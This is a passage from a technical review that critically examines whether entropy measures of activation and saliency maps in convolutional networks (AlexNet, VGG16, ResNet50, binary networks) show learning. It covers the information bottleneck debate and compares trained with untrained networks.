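This is true, but it compares the compound with the sum of its parts. Yu and colleagues also state that a joint entropy is at least as large as the largest individual entropy, so the compound is never less uncertain than either part. For example, if two letters are independent and each is equally likely to be any of four, each letter has 2 bits of entropy and the two-letter word has 4, so moving from letters to words doubles the entropy per sign.

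The inequality H(X,Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y) cannot show that entropy falls from one level to the next, because the pair (X,Y) has the same entropy before and after anyone calls it a word. A more charitable reading is that the inequality describes how learning words helps a reader. Someone who treats the two letters as unrelated needs H(X) + H(Y) bits to describe them, while someone who knows which letters go together needs only H(X,Y). The difference is the mutual information between the letters, a redundancy that was already in the text and that the reader learns to use.

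A convolution adds up its inputs, so it isn't a compound. If two independent pixels are each on half of the time and a filter gives each a weight of 1, the output is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, more than either pixel's 1 bit but less than the pair's 2 bits. With weights of 1 and 2, the output has four equally likely values and keeps the full 2 bits. Whether a convolution merges different inputs therefore depends on its weights, and the two types of superization do not correspond to pooling and convolution.

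Muşat and Andonie measure the information that an observer extracts between two layers as the difference between their entropies, H_k − H_{k+1}. For entropy over inputs in a deterministic network, that difference is exactly the information discarded. Discarding information can be called extraction only in the sense that it isolates what remains, and only if what remains still identifies the label.

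The theorem is even further from what they compute, because it uses the probabilities of signs in a repertoire, while they use the probabilities of pairs of neighbouring pixels in one heatmap. Successive saliency maps also do not form a chain, so the data processing inequality does not apply to them. Grad-CAM computes each map from its own layer's activations and gradients, which means that the saliency map of layer 5 is not a function of the saliency map of layer 4.

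Muşat and Andonie call the theorem a simplification. They expected pooling to lower spatial entropy more than convolution does, and they report that result. In their 2022 paper, they add that entropy need not fall steadily and can first rise to a peak, a rise they call informational adaptation, before it falls. This makes the theory harder to test. If a rise counts as adaptation and a fall as superization, a measured curve can count for or against the theory only if the theory predicts in advance where the peak will come.

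### Entropy within a map can move either way

The entropy of a map can rise while the information in it falls. If a 4×4 map has one lit pixel that is equally likely to be anywhere, the pixel's position carries 4 bits about the input, and the map's histogram entropy is 0.34 bits. Max pooling with 2×2 blocks leaves a 2×2 map with one lit value. This raises the histogram entropy to 0.81 bits but reduces the information carried by the position to 2 bits. Position entropy is zero before and after pooling because all of the activation in each map is in one place.

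Aura matrix entropy can behave the same way. In a large map made of 2×2 blocks, each black or white at random, half of all pairs of neighbouring pixels lie in the same block, which lowers the aura matrix entropy to 0.81. A filter with a stride of 4 can copy every fourth pixel in each direction. The copied pixels come from different blocks and are independent, so the aura matrix entropy rises to about 1, even though three quarters of the blocks are lost.

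Entropy can also fall without any loss of information. In a row of 16 pixels with the values 0 to 15, every value is different, so the histogram entropy is 4 bits. A filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, with zero padding at the border, turns the row into a zero followed by fifteen ones. The histogram entropy falls to 0.34 bits, but a running total restores the original row exactly.

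In *The Dynamics of Image Processing by Feature Maps in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Hesselroth and Schulten (2018) simulated the early stages of vision with a linear network and tested it on a real photograph. The first stage subtracts a blurred surround from each point, as cells in the retina do, and the second consists of edge detectors. The histogram entropy fell from 7.89 bits for the photograph to 6.24 after the first stage and 6.00 after the second. Yet they could rebuild a close likeness of the filtered image from the edge detectors' accumulated activity. They attributed the fall to the statistics of images, because broad areas of even brightness produce values clustered near zero. They interpreted the lower entropy as a more efficient representation, which seems right for this network, but they needed the reconstruction to show it.

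### The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers have already argued at length over whether networks learn by compressing their inputs, and the argument went wrong in ways that matter for activation maps. It began with the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999. A good representation T, on this view, keeps as little information about the input as it can while keeping what is relevant to the label. Formally, it minimizes

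$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities while training a small, non-convolutional network. The network sorted the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. Its activation function, tanh, kept every activation between −1 and 1. To get probabilities, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of binned activations occurred. They repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points.

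Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed two phases of training. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label, which they called fitting. Over the next several thousand epochs, the layers lost information about the input, which they called compression. They believed that compression was largely responsible for the network's ability to generalize, or classify examples outside the training data. They attributed compression to the randomness of training, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples.

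When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also reduced the information about the label, which fits this account poorly. They compared this to overfitting, where a network learns quirks of its training examples.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared from those layers. They also found no compression phase in a larger ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

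They explained the difference with a model of three neurons in a row. A random input passes through one weight and then through tanh, and the result goes into one of 30 bins. When the weight is small, the outputs stay near zero and fill few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread out and the entropy rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall into the two outermost bins and the entropy drops to about 1 bit. Training tends to enlarge the weights, so the entropy rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading as the weight grows.

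Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalization do not always occur together. Some of their networks generalized well without compressing, and a tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed while it overfitted. Training on all examples at once, which removes the randomness, produced the same compression in tanh networks.

In one experiment, they gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered to the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell. Its total information about the input did not fall, because it was learning more about the relevant inputs at the same time. A network can therefore select what matters without lowering its overall entropy.

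#### Infinite information and clusters

A more basic problem underlies the dispute over tanh. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) cites a theorem by Amjad and Geiger that the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer of a deterministic network is infinite. Roughly speaking, a real number has infinitely many digits, and a layer that never maps two inputs to the same output preserves all of them. Removing a finite amount of information would leave the mutual information infinite, so it can't show compression.

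Measuring entropy over a finite set of images doesn't help much. If each of 10,000 images produces a different output, the entropy is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, regardless of the layer or the stage of training. It is lower only if two or more images produce exactly the same output.

Binning makes the entropy finite and variable, but its value then depends on the bins. Doubling all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer and halving the weights of the next one leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It also doubles the range of the layer's activations, which can raise the entropy by up to one bit per neuron if the bin width is fixed. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that compute the same function with different amounts of "information" about the input.

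According to the summary by Muşat and Andonie, Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added a little random noise to the network's layers, which makes the mutual information finite, and found that such a network still performs much like a deterministic one. On the original 12-input task, the noisy network did compress. The compression came from clustering, in which the layer's outputs for different inputs, mostly inputs of the same class, moved closer together until the noise made them hard to tell apart.

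The binned measurements therefore show how tightly the outputs cluster compared with the width of a bin or the size of the noise. Clustering by class is a real and interesting change in a network, but it is geometric, and one can measure it directly.

#### Larger convolutional networks

Counting binned patterns doesn't work for a layer with thousands of activations, so Wickstrøm and colleagues used a matrix-based entropy, which needs no bins. They applied it to VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, which they trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The method is a form of spectral entropy. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of images in a batch, rescales the table so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and takes the entropy of those eigenvalues.

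It does need a similarity scale. If the scale is so narrow that each image resembles only itself, a batch of n images has an entropy of log₂ n. If it is so wide that all images look alike, the entropy is zero. The choice of scale therefore affects the entropy much as the choice of bin width does.

Wickstrøm and colleagues saw both fitting and compression in VGG16, but the compression was mostly in the training images and less visible in the test images. Under a common stopping rule, training often ended before compression began. Muşat and Andonie report that Wickstrøm's group took this as a sign that compression is linked to overfitting, the opposite of the original claim.

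Muşat and Andonie looked for the two phases in saliency maps, also with VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The mutual information between maps rose for a few epochs and then followed no pattern, and they concluded that it showed no compression. The spatial entropy of most layers rose early in training and levelled off. They still see a likeness to the information bottleneck, because entropy drops at the next downsampling step. But that drop occurs from one layer to another, while the disputed compression phase occurs within a single layer during training.

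### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

It is still unsettled whether compression is a general phase of training, and evidence published between the original exchange and 2025 is mixed. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both a fitting phase and a compression phase in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) describes a noisy network with no clear large-scale compression phase, in which the number of phases seemed to vary between layers.

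Recent theoretical work mostly accepts the objections. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) agrees that the compression term is constant or infinite in deterministic networks and replaces the formula. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to estimators that are sensitive to their settings and biased on small samples. The idea is still useful, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies it to the training of language models.

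The cleanest experiment is Nothnagel and Geiger's, from May 2026. They trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden layers consist of neurons that are either on or off, so each layer's entropy over inputs is finite and can be estimated without choosing bins. But they still had to estimate it from a limited number of images, and with 10,000 test images they found the estimate reliable only for layers of up to about ten neurons. In wider layers, almost every image produces its own pattern, and the estimate settles at log₂ N for N images, whatever the true value. They argue that this problem affected several earlier studies.

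The limit is severe for convolutional layers, because a single 13×13 map of on/off values has 2¹⁶⁹ possible states. The theorem about entropy over inputs applies to such a layer, but we cannot measure how much the entropy falls by counting patterns.

Within the reliable range, compression was common, with the layer's entropy ending at least 25% below its peak in a large majority of experiments. In one network for handwritten digits, it settled just above log₂ 10, which suggests that the layer had collapsed to about ten patterns, one for each digit. Because that network also reached 96.8% accuracy, it is a very good example of gathering.

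Compression did not usually go with better generalization, though. Nothnagel and Geiger computed rank correlations between a layer's final entropy and accuracy on unseen data for 19 combinations of task, architecture and layer. Lower entropy went with significantly lower accuracy in 12 of them, although two of those involve layers slightly too wide for a reliable estimate. It went with significantly higher accuracy in four, and the other three showed no significant relation. Their explanation, as in the cats and dogs example, is that a layer can lose entropy by dropping irrelevant detail or by becoming uninformative about the task.

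In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of a layer's own input can be reconstructed from its output, without using entropy. They trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches of input that a filter reads, and recorded the share of the variance that it recovered. In seven of the nine convolutional networks they tested, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers with filters larger than one pixel.

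Deep layers tend to discard more of what reaches them, at least as measured by a linear decoder. Most of this comes from the architecture. The best predictor of the loss was the number of directions in which the input patches vary, compared with the number of channels available to describe them. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's weights with random ones, recovery changed little on average. Across 13 trained networks, including four trained on CIFAR images, the average difference in recovery (trained minus random) ranged from −0.10 to +0.04, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. It was negative in ten networks, so trained weights usually preserved slightly less.

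Copying only the trained network's sparsity (the share of inputs for which each channel is active) onto random weights lowered recovery in all 13 cases. Sparsity usually lowers histogram entropy too, so a layer with low histogram entropy can also have lost information, though not necessarily information about the class.

### What each entropy supports

A change in entropy supports a different conclusion for each definition:

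| Entropy | A fall shows that | A rise shows that |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer over inputs, from one layer to the next | the later layer discards that many bits about the input | the estimate is wrong, or the layers do not form a deterministic chain |
| Whole layer over inputs, in one layer during training | the layer's output reveals less about which input it received | the output reveals more about the input, relevant or not |
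| Histogram entropy | values crowd into fewer bins | values spread more evenly over the bins |
| Position entropy | activation occupies fewer places, or the map has fewer places | more places share the activation |
| Aura matrix entropy | neighbours predict each other better, or the map has too few pairs | neighbours predict each other less well, relative to a pixel's own entropy |
| Feature entropy | the layout of a unit's map varies less among images of one class | the layout varies more |
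| Neuron-state entropy | the neuron is closer to always on or always off | inputs divide more evenly between on and off |
| Spectral entropy | outputs vary mainly along fewer directions | outputs vary along more directions |

Spectral entropy can fall without any loss of information. Multiplying one neuron's output by 100 makes a single direction dominate a layer's covariance matrix and lowers the spectral entropy, but dividing by 100 restores the original activations. Feature entropy is calculated for one class at a time, so a unit that produces the same map for every image in the dataset scores as low as a perfect cat detector.

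Neuron-state entropy is an upper limit on how much information a neuron's on/off state can carry about the class. A neuron that is on for one image in a hundred has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so its state can carry at most 0.08 bits about the class. But the limit is a poor guide to which neurons matter. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, a neuron that turns on for exactly one class has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, all of which is class information, while a neuron that turns on for half of the images regardless of their class has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no class information.

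## Does spatial entropy fall with depth, and is learning the cause?

Spatial entropy falls with depth in standard convolutional networks, but it falls almost as much in untrained ones. Muşat and Andonie report values for both in *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning*, so we can work out how much of the decline depends on training.

Muşat and Andonie calculated the aura matrix entropy of Grad-CAM saliency maps at successive layers of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, three image classifiers from 2012 to 2015. The trained versions used PyTorch's pretrained ImageNet weights, and the untrained versions used random weights. They tested only two classes of photographs, beavers from ImageNet's training set and kangaroos from Caltech101. They used the kangaroos to check the values on photographs from outside the training data. They also trained each network further on Caltech101 and measured the kangaroos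 again. They ran the untrained networks only on the beavers.

### From the first layer to the last

These are the values for the beaver photographs:

| Network | Weights | First layer | Last layer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | trained | 0.683 | 0.311 | 0.37 |
| AlexNet | random | 0.682 | 0.304 | 0.38 |
| VGG16 | trained | 0.852 | 0.313 | 0.54 |
| VGG16 | random | 0.785 | 0.344 | 0.44 |
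| ResNet50 | trained | 0.785 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50 | random | 0.657 | 0.302 | 0.36 |

Spatial entropy falls with depth as much in AlexNet with random weights as with trained ones. The fall with random weights is 82% as large as with trained weights in VGG16, and 71% as large in ResNet50.

AlexNet is the only one of the three for which Muşat and Andonie list every pooling layer, so it gives the best view of where the entropy drops. The map sizes below are those of the layers themselves:

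| Layer | Map size | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 55×55 | 0.683 | 0.682 |
| ReLU | 55×55 | 0.681 | 0.680 |
| **First pooling** | 27×27 | 0.525 | 0.511 |
| Second convolution | 27×27 | 0.531 | 0.510 |
| ReLU | 27×27 | 0.523 | 0.510 |
| **Second pooling** | 13×13 | 0.415 | 0.395 |
| Third convolution | 13×13 | 0.442 | 0.386 |
| ReLU | 13×13 | 0.433 | 0.386 |
| Fourth convolution | 13×13 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
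| ReLU | 13×13 | 0.421 | 0.393 |
| Fifth convolution | 13×13 | 0.406 | 0.393 |
| ReLU | 13×13 | 0.393 | 0.395 |
| **Third pooling** | 6×6 | 0.311 | 0.304 |

The three pooling steps account for 93% of the fall in the trained network and 99% in the untrained one.

Muşat and Andonie take the drops at pooling as support for their theory that pooling (type I superization) noticeably lowers spatial entropy, while convolution (type II) leaves it roughly unchanged. The trained AlexNet values fit this theory, but the values with random weights fit it slightly better. Muşat and Andonie don't discuss the untrained values for the three standard networks.

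They could accept the untrained result without contradiction. Max pooling merges patterns whatever the weights are, so if superization means only this merging, it also happens in an untrained network. But they also want superization to explain how a network reaches its decisions, and AlexNet with random weights has nearly the same entropy curve even though it classifies no better than chance.

In *Signs and Supersigns in Deep Learning*, Andonie and Muşat (2024) complicate the theory by describing pooling as a combination of filtering and subsampling, and therefore of both types of superization. If pooling involves both types, a drop in entropy at a pooling layer can no longer show which type caused it. Andonie and Muşat also write that entropy generally, but not always, falls with depth.

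### Where training makes a difference

The third, fourth and fifth convolutions of AlexNet all produce 13×13 maps, so downsampling cannot affect comparisons among them. In the trained network, the entropy rises from 0.415 to 0.442 at the third convolution and then declines at every step, to 0.393. In the untrained network, it stays between 0.386 and 0.395. The same decline appears in the trained network on the kangaroo photographs (from 0.451 to 0.388) and in the version with further training (from 0.447 to 0.378).

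This is probably the paper's best sign that training produces some kind of concentration, but it is a modest one. The decline of 0.05 is about an eighth of the total fall, and it only removes a surplus that training had created, bringing the trained network back to the untrained level by the last ReLU.

VGG16 shows something similar in its later layers. Between the rows labelled "conv10" and "conv12", entropy falls from 0.549 to 0.511 in the trained network and stays at 0.516 in the untrained one. Between "conv13" and "conv14", it falls from 0.421 to 0.387 in the trained network and rises from 0.404 to 0.429 in the untrained one. VGG16 has only 13 convolutional layers, so these labels can't simply count convolutions, and it is unclear which rows share a map size.

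The largest differences are in ResNet50, whose layers form four blocks after an initial convolution:

| ResNet50 | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.785 | 0.685 | 0.591 | 0.457 | 0.285 |
| Random | 0.657 | 0.511 | 0.419 | 0.340 | 0.302 |
| Difference | +0.128 | +0.174 | +0.172 | +0.118 | −0.017 |

Through most of the network, training makes the saliency maps less predictable from pixel to pixel. The trained network's entropy drops below the untrained network's only in the last block, and only slightly. Entropy therefore falls more steeply in the trained ResNet50 almost entirely because it starts higher. One possible explanation is that trained filters pick out fine edges and textures that random filters blur together, and that this detail disappears from the saliency map only near the output. The published values can't confirm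 this, but they fit poorly with a network that gathers information steadily from the first layer onwards.

The reliability of these differences is hard to judge, because Muşat and Andonie give no error bars and do not state how many photographs they averaged. Comparing the two classes gives a rough idea of how much the choice of photographs matters. In the trained networks, the values for beavers and kangaroos differ by at most 0.015 at any layer. The gaps of 0.12 to 0.17 in ResNet50 are about ten times larger, so the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain them. Muşat and Andonie list one untrained value per layer and do not mention repeating the measurement with new random weights, so the choice of weights might explain part of the gaps.

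It is also somewhat unclear what a saliency map from an untrained network represents. Grad-CAM highlights the positions that raise a class score, and an untrained network's class scores are arbitrary. The control has the same architecture and uses the same method as the trained network, but it has no meaningful class for Grad-CAM to explain.

Muşat and Andonie came close to a more direct test. They trained all three architectures on Caltech101, starting either from the ImageNet weights or from random ones. With the ImageNet weights, accuracy was 83% for AlexNet, 87% for VGG16 and 93% for ResNet50. With random weights, it was 42%, 62% and 43%, which they attribute to overfitting on a training set of only about 9,000 photographs. If low or steeply falling entropy reflects good abstraction, the entropy curves of the good and the poor networks should differ, but they report only accuracies for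 the poor networks, not entropy curves.

For the good ones, the entropies on kangaroo images hardly changed with the extra training. The largest change was 0.013 in AlexNet, 0.011 in ResNet50 and 0.040 in VGG16 (at "conv14").

### How much comes from the size of the maps?

A shrinking grid lowers aura matrix entropy even for random noise. To compare that effect with the published values, we would need to know whether Muşat and Andonie measured each saliency map at its own size or first enlarged it to the size of the input, but they don't specify this in their papers. They started from the Grad-CAM code in Ozbulak's *PyTorch CNN Visualizations* (2019), a collection that includes heatmaps laid over the input photograph. Overlaying a heatmap requires enlarging it, but they could have calculated the entropy before or after that step.

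Muşat and Andonie give a better clue in their 2022 paper, where they calculate the mutual information between the saliency maps of the first layer and a deeper layer by comparing the same positions in both. In VGG16 the two maps differ in size, so one must be resized before the formula can be applied. If they reused their earlier procedure, the maps in the first paper were probably as large as the input.

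The values are also some evidence of this. The zeros in a heatmap often form solid patches. If about half of the rows in a 13×13 heatmap are zero and the remaining rows have no repeated values, its aura matrix entropy is about 0.02, but the reported values at that stage of AlexNet are around 0.4.

Noise produces most of the fall under either procedure. For maps at their own size, a rough stand-in for a Grad-CAM heatmap is noise with 256 grey levels in which a random half of the pixels are zero. For enlarged maps, the relevant comparison is noise that starts at each layer's size and is then smoothly interpolated up to 224×224:

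| Map size | Half-zero noise, own size | Noise, enlarged | AlexNet, random | AlexNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55×55 | 0.67 | about 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 27×27 | 0.55 | about 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 13×13 | 0.46 | about 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 6×6 | 0.36 | about 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The spatial entropy of the noise falls by 0.31 under the first procedure and by about 0.35 under the second, compared with 0.37 for trained AlexNet. VGG16 has a wider range of map sizes, from 224×224 to 7×7. Over that range, the entropy of enlarged noise falls from 0.87 to about 0.45, close to the fall of 0.44 in untrained VGG16.

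The curve alone is not evidence of aggregation, even though AlexNet's saliency maps are surely not noise, because a curve of this shape and height can arise when the maps contain nothing to aggregate.

The same caution applies to their saliency maps of a CIFAR-10 truck at successive layers of VGG16. They point out that the bright regions become more structured and connected with depth. But VGG16 halves the width and height of its maps four times before the last block of convolutions, so a 32×32 image is only 2×2 by then. Four values enlarged to fill a picture will look like one or two connected blobs whatever the network has learned.

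### A network that keeps its maps at full size

Muşat and Andonie did run one experiment in which map size is not a factor. To study convolution without pooling, they built a small network for CIFAR-10 that never downsamples. They started from LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, removed every pooling layer and every stride above one, and added two convolutional layers. The resulting network has four convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and 6, 16, 24 and 32 channels, followed by three fully connected layers. All the maps are 32×32, like the input, so it doesn't matter whether the code enlarges them.

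They trained this network for 20 epochs, to an accuracy of about 72%, and compared it with an untrained copy:

| Layer | Trained | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.427 | 0.595 | −0.168 |
| ReLU | 0.445 | 0.606 | −0.161 |
| Second convolution | 0.451 | 0.580 | −0.130 |
| ReLU | 0.503 | 0.619 | −0.116 |
| Third convolution | 0.435 | 0.610 | −0.175 |
| ReLU | 0.466 | 0.612 | −0.146 |
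| Fourth convolution | 0.419 | 0.567 | −0.149 |
| ReLU | 0.442 | 0.580 | −0.138 |

From the first row to the last, entropy rises by 0.014 in the trained network and falls by 0.015 in the untrained one. The fall with depth disappears when the downsampling is removed. Muşat and Andonie also conclude that convolution by itself does not systematically lower spatial entropy.

Training lowers the entropy here at every layer, by 0.12 to 0.17, which is the opposite of its effect in ResNet50. The trained saliency maps are therefore more orderly than the untrained ones, and this is the paper's most favourable comparison for an account based on concentration. However, the difference is already close to its largest in the first convolution and does not grow with depth.

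The early filters may not have changed. Grad-CAM's channel weights depend on all the later layers, so the first layer's saliency map can become more orderly if those layers come to weight its more orderly channels more heavily. Measuring the activation maps directly would show whether the filters had changed.

The design also has weaknesses as a test of type II superization. Muşat and Andonie added the extra convolutions so that units could cover larger parts of the image. But after four 3×3 convolutions with a stride of one, a unit still covers only a 9×9 patch of the 32×32 photograph, which is too small for most whole objects. Downsampling makes receptive fields grow quickly, so removing it also removes most of the composition the experiment was meant to isolate. The convolutions also hold only about 11,500 of the network's roughly 4 million weights. Almost all the rest connect the last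 maps to the first fully connected layer, so much of the learning may take place there.

Dilated filters, which skip pixels, would let receptive fields grow while the maps stay at 32×32. A network built from them would be a fairer test of whether composing parts into objects changes spatial entropy.

### Histogram entropy in CNNSlicer

Shen and Shen studied activation maps instead of saliency maps, using CNNSlicer, a program they built to explore the entropies inside a network. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and plotted the histogram entropy of every channel over training, with a separate line for each of the ten classes.

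They compared the first layer with the eleventh. Channels in the first layer had higher entropy overall, with similar values for all ten classes. In the eleventh layer, entropy was lower and differed more between classes. They suggest that early filters extract detail common to all images, much of it irrelevant to the task, and that later filters combine this detail into features specific to certain classes.

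The lower entropy in the eleventh layer doesn't need that explanation, because later layers usually have smaller maps and ReLU can leave more zeros in them, both of which lower histogram entropy. The differences between classes are more interesting, because an effect of map size would lower all ten lines together. If a channel's entropy depends on whether the picture contains a ship or a frog, the channel's output differs between the two. This does not show that the network learned the difference, since some classes have busier photographs than others. Shen and Shen found that "airplane" had the lowest total entropy of any class in the third layer, and photographs of aircraft often contain a lot of plain sky. Their lines begin at the start of training, so they could easily have compared the class differences with those in the nearly untrained network, but they did not.

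In the same layer they chose a channel with an entropy of only 1.8 bits. To see what it retained, they used a deconvolutional network, which runs the original network's operations backwards to turn one activation map into a picture. The picture contained less detail than one from a channel with higher entropy, so they concluded that the low-entropy filter removes too much. But the filter may usefully respond to only a few kinds of pattern. They didn't remove it to see whether accuracy dropped.

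CNNSlicer also measures how much information two channels in different layers share. For each channel, Shen and Shen take pairs of images and calculate the distance between each pair's activation maps. They then count how often each distance in one channel occurs with each distance in the other, using a two-dimensional histogram, and calculate the mutual information from these counts. High mutual information means that knowing how different two images are in the first channel helps predict how different they are in the second.

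At the end of training, this quantity was lower between the first and fifth layers than between the first and third, and lower still between the first and seventh. For the first and fifth layers, it also declined from epoch 0 to epoch 120. This decline is better evidence of learning than the fall in histogram entropy, because epoch 0 is in effect an untrained control with the same architecture and map sizes. As the network learned, its fifth layer came to arrange the images differently from its first. We would expect this if the network was starting to group images by class, but the measure doesn't use the labels, so it can't confirm that. Shen and Shen show the decline as a change in heatmap colours and give no average, so its size is hard to judge.

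They also noticed that many channels behaved almost identically early in training and that this redundancy diminished later. Some remained at epoch 100, when two filters in the third layer still produced very similar maps for the same photographs.

### Spatial entropy during training

In their 2022 paper, Muşat and Andonie found that spatial entropy, averaged over 50 random training images, rose early and then plateaued as VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. The rise agrees with one finding in the first paper, that the early layers of VGG16 had higher entropy with trained weights than with random ones. It disagrees with the result for the custom network, where training lowered the entropy of every layer.

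The rise was most abrupt in the early layers. Muşat and Andonie suggest that a network learns simple features such as edges before it learns the parts of objects. They cite earlier work in which a single image, altered in many ways, was enough to train the first few layers.

Their wording makes the result sound closer to the information bottleneck than it is. They call the flat stretch a compression phase, and one passage describes entropy rising to a peak and then decreasing, although their discussion reports no decrease within a layer.

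They also plotted entropy for the layers just before and just after four of VGG16's pooling steps, and found that the later layer's entropy levelled off at about where the earlier layer's had started. They infer from this that a network needs to raise its entropy up to a bound set by the previous layers.

In VGG16, a trained layer after pooling has about the same entropy as the untrained layer before pooling. A rough check using the first paper's values suggests that this pattern does not hold in AlexNet. The trained second convolution has an entropy of 0.531, while the untrained ReLU before the first pooling has 0.680. At the next pooling step, the values are 0.442 and 0.510. The match in VGG16 may be a coincidence, or it may depend on the dataset.

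A few layers did not follow the usual course, and Muşat and Andonie plot one of them, layer 28. They have no firm explanation but suspect that such layers contain redundant information. Map size may be a simpler explanation. They count from zero and include the ReLU and pooling layers, so layer 28 is the last convolution, and its maps are 2×2. At that size, aura matrix entropy is −0.5 if the four values all differ and 0.23 if only one of them is above zero. If the code enlarged the maps first, the entropy describes a smooth blend of four numbers. A change from one epoch to the next could therefore reflect how many of the four are zero and have little to do with redundancy.

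Small maps also weaken the finding that mutual information between saliency maps showed no compression. The deepest layer Muşat and Andonie plotted for this measure is layer 16, a pooling layer with 4×4 maps. Comparing a 32×32 map with sixteen numbers stretched to the same size cannot show much about how a layer compresses its input. The lack of compression in these plots is therefore weak evidence against the information bottleneck, and the early rise does little to support it.

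### Other networks

The measurements over depth cover three standard architectures and the small custom network. Among the standard ones, only AlexNet, the oldest, has a value for every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. Muşat and Andonie (2022) write that ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet show the same rise and plateau during training as VGG16, but they include no figures for them. In *Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the summary of his doctoral thesis, Muşat reprints the values for AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. He also calculates the spatial entropy of activation maps in MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. He uses this entropy as a target for pruning and reports the accuracy of the pruned networks, not how entropy changes with depth.

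All the depth measurements of aura matrix entropy described here come from the same two researchers, Andonie and Muşat, so independent replication would be valuable. In their 2024 overview, they write that, to their knowledge, theirs are the only applications of computational semiotics to deep networks. They replot the AlexNet values there and refer to the first paper for similar results with VGG16 and ResNet50.

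## Does entropy measured across many images reveal what units have learned?

A unit has learned something about cats if its output depends on whether the image shows a cat. The spatial entropy of a single map can't show this, because it is calculated from only one image. Several researchers therefore calculate entropy across many images, and one such measure separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than the entropy of saliency maps does. But low entropy across images of one class shows only that a unit's output is consistent, not that the unit detects the class.

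### Feature entropy, step by step

Zhao and Zhang (2021) introduced feature entropy in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*. They developed it further in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022. They reasoned that if a unit detects something typical of a class, its strongest activations should have a similar layout in every image of that class. To compare layouts, they reduce each activation map to one number:

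1. Treat the map as a graph. A 14×14 map becomes 14 points, and the value in row i and column j becomes the strength of the edge between points i and j. Row j and column i describe the same edge, so keep the larger of the two values. Ignore the diagonal.
2. Start with no edges and add them one at a time, strongest first. With 14 points there are 91 possible edges.
3. Whenever three points are all joined to one another, fill in the triangle between them.
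4. Stop when the first hole appears, meaning a closed loop that no filled triangles cover. The number of edges at that moment is the "birth time".

In Zhao and Zhang's small example, the edges (1,2), (2,4), (4,3) and (3,1) form a loop. The edges (1,4) and (2,3), which would cut across it, are missing, so the loop stays open. If these are the first four edges, the birth time is 4. No map can have an earlier birth time, because a loop of three edges is a triangle, which step 3 fills at once.

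Zhao and Zhang repeat this for 100 images of one class and take the entropy of the birth times:

$$H = -\sum_b P(b)\,\log P(b)$$

P(b) is the fraction of images with birth time b. If every image gives the same birth time, the entropy is zero.

Some maps never produce a hole, usually because most of their values are zero, so they have no birth time. A unit's selective rate, ε, is the share of images whose maps have one. It was only 26% for one unit that Zhao and Zhang examined in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. A unit that is inactive for almost every image would have an entropy near zero and look extremely consistent. To prevent this, when ε is below 0.1, Zhao and Zhang replace the entropy with (1 − ε) log N, where N is the number of images.

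This creates a large jump at the threshold. With 100 images, a unit with ten birth times has a feature entropy of at most 0.66 bits by the formula above, while a unit with nine has 6.05 bits.

Missing birth times also lower the entropy of units above the threshold. If all 100 images have birth times, spread evenly over ten values, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If half of the images then lose their birth times and the rest stay spread evenly over the same ten values, the entropy falls to 2.2 bits, although the layouts are no more regular than before.

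### Trained and untrained units

Feature entropy falls with depth in a trained VGG16 but not clearly in an untrained one. Feature entropy also depends on map size. A 4×4 map of random noise has a birth time only if its first four edges form a loop, which has a probability of one in five, and the birth time is then always 4, so noise on such a small map looks perfectly regular. But the untrained VGG16 has maps of the same sizes as the trained one, so shrinking maps alone can't explain why only the trained network shows a clear fall. This is much better evidence of learning than the saliency-map values for AlexNet, which fell just as far with random weights.

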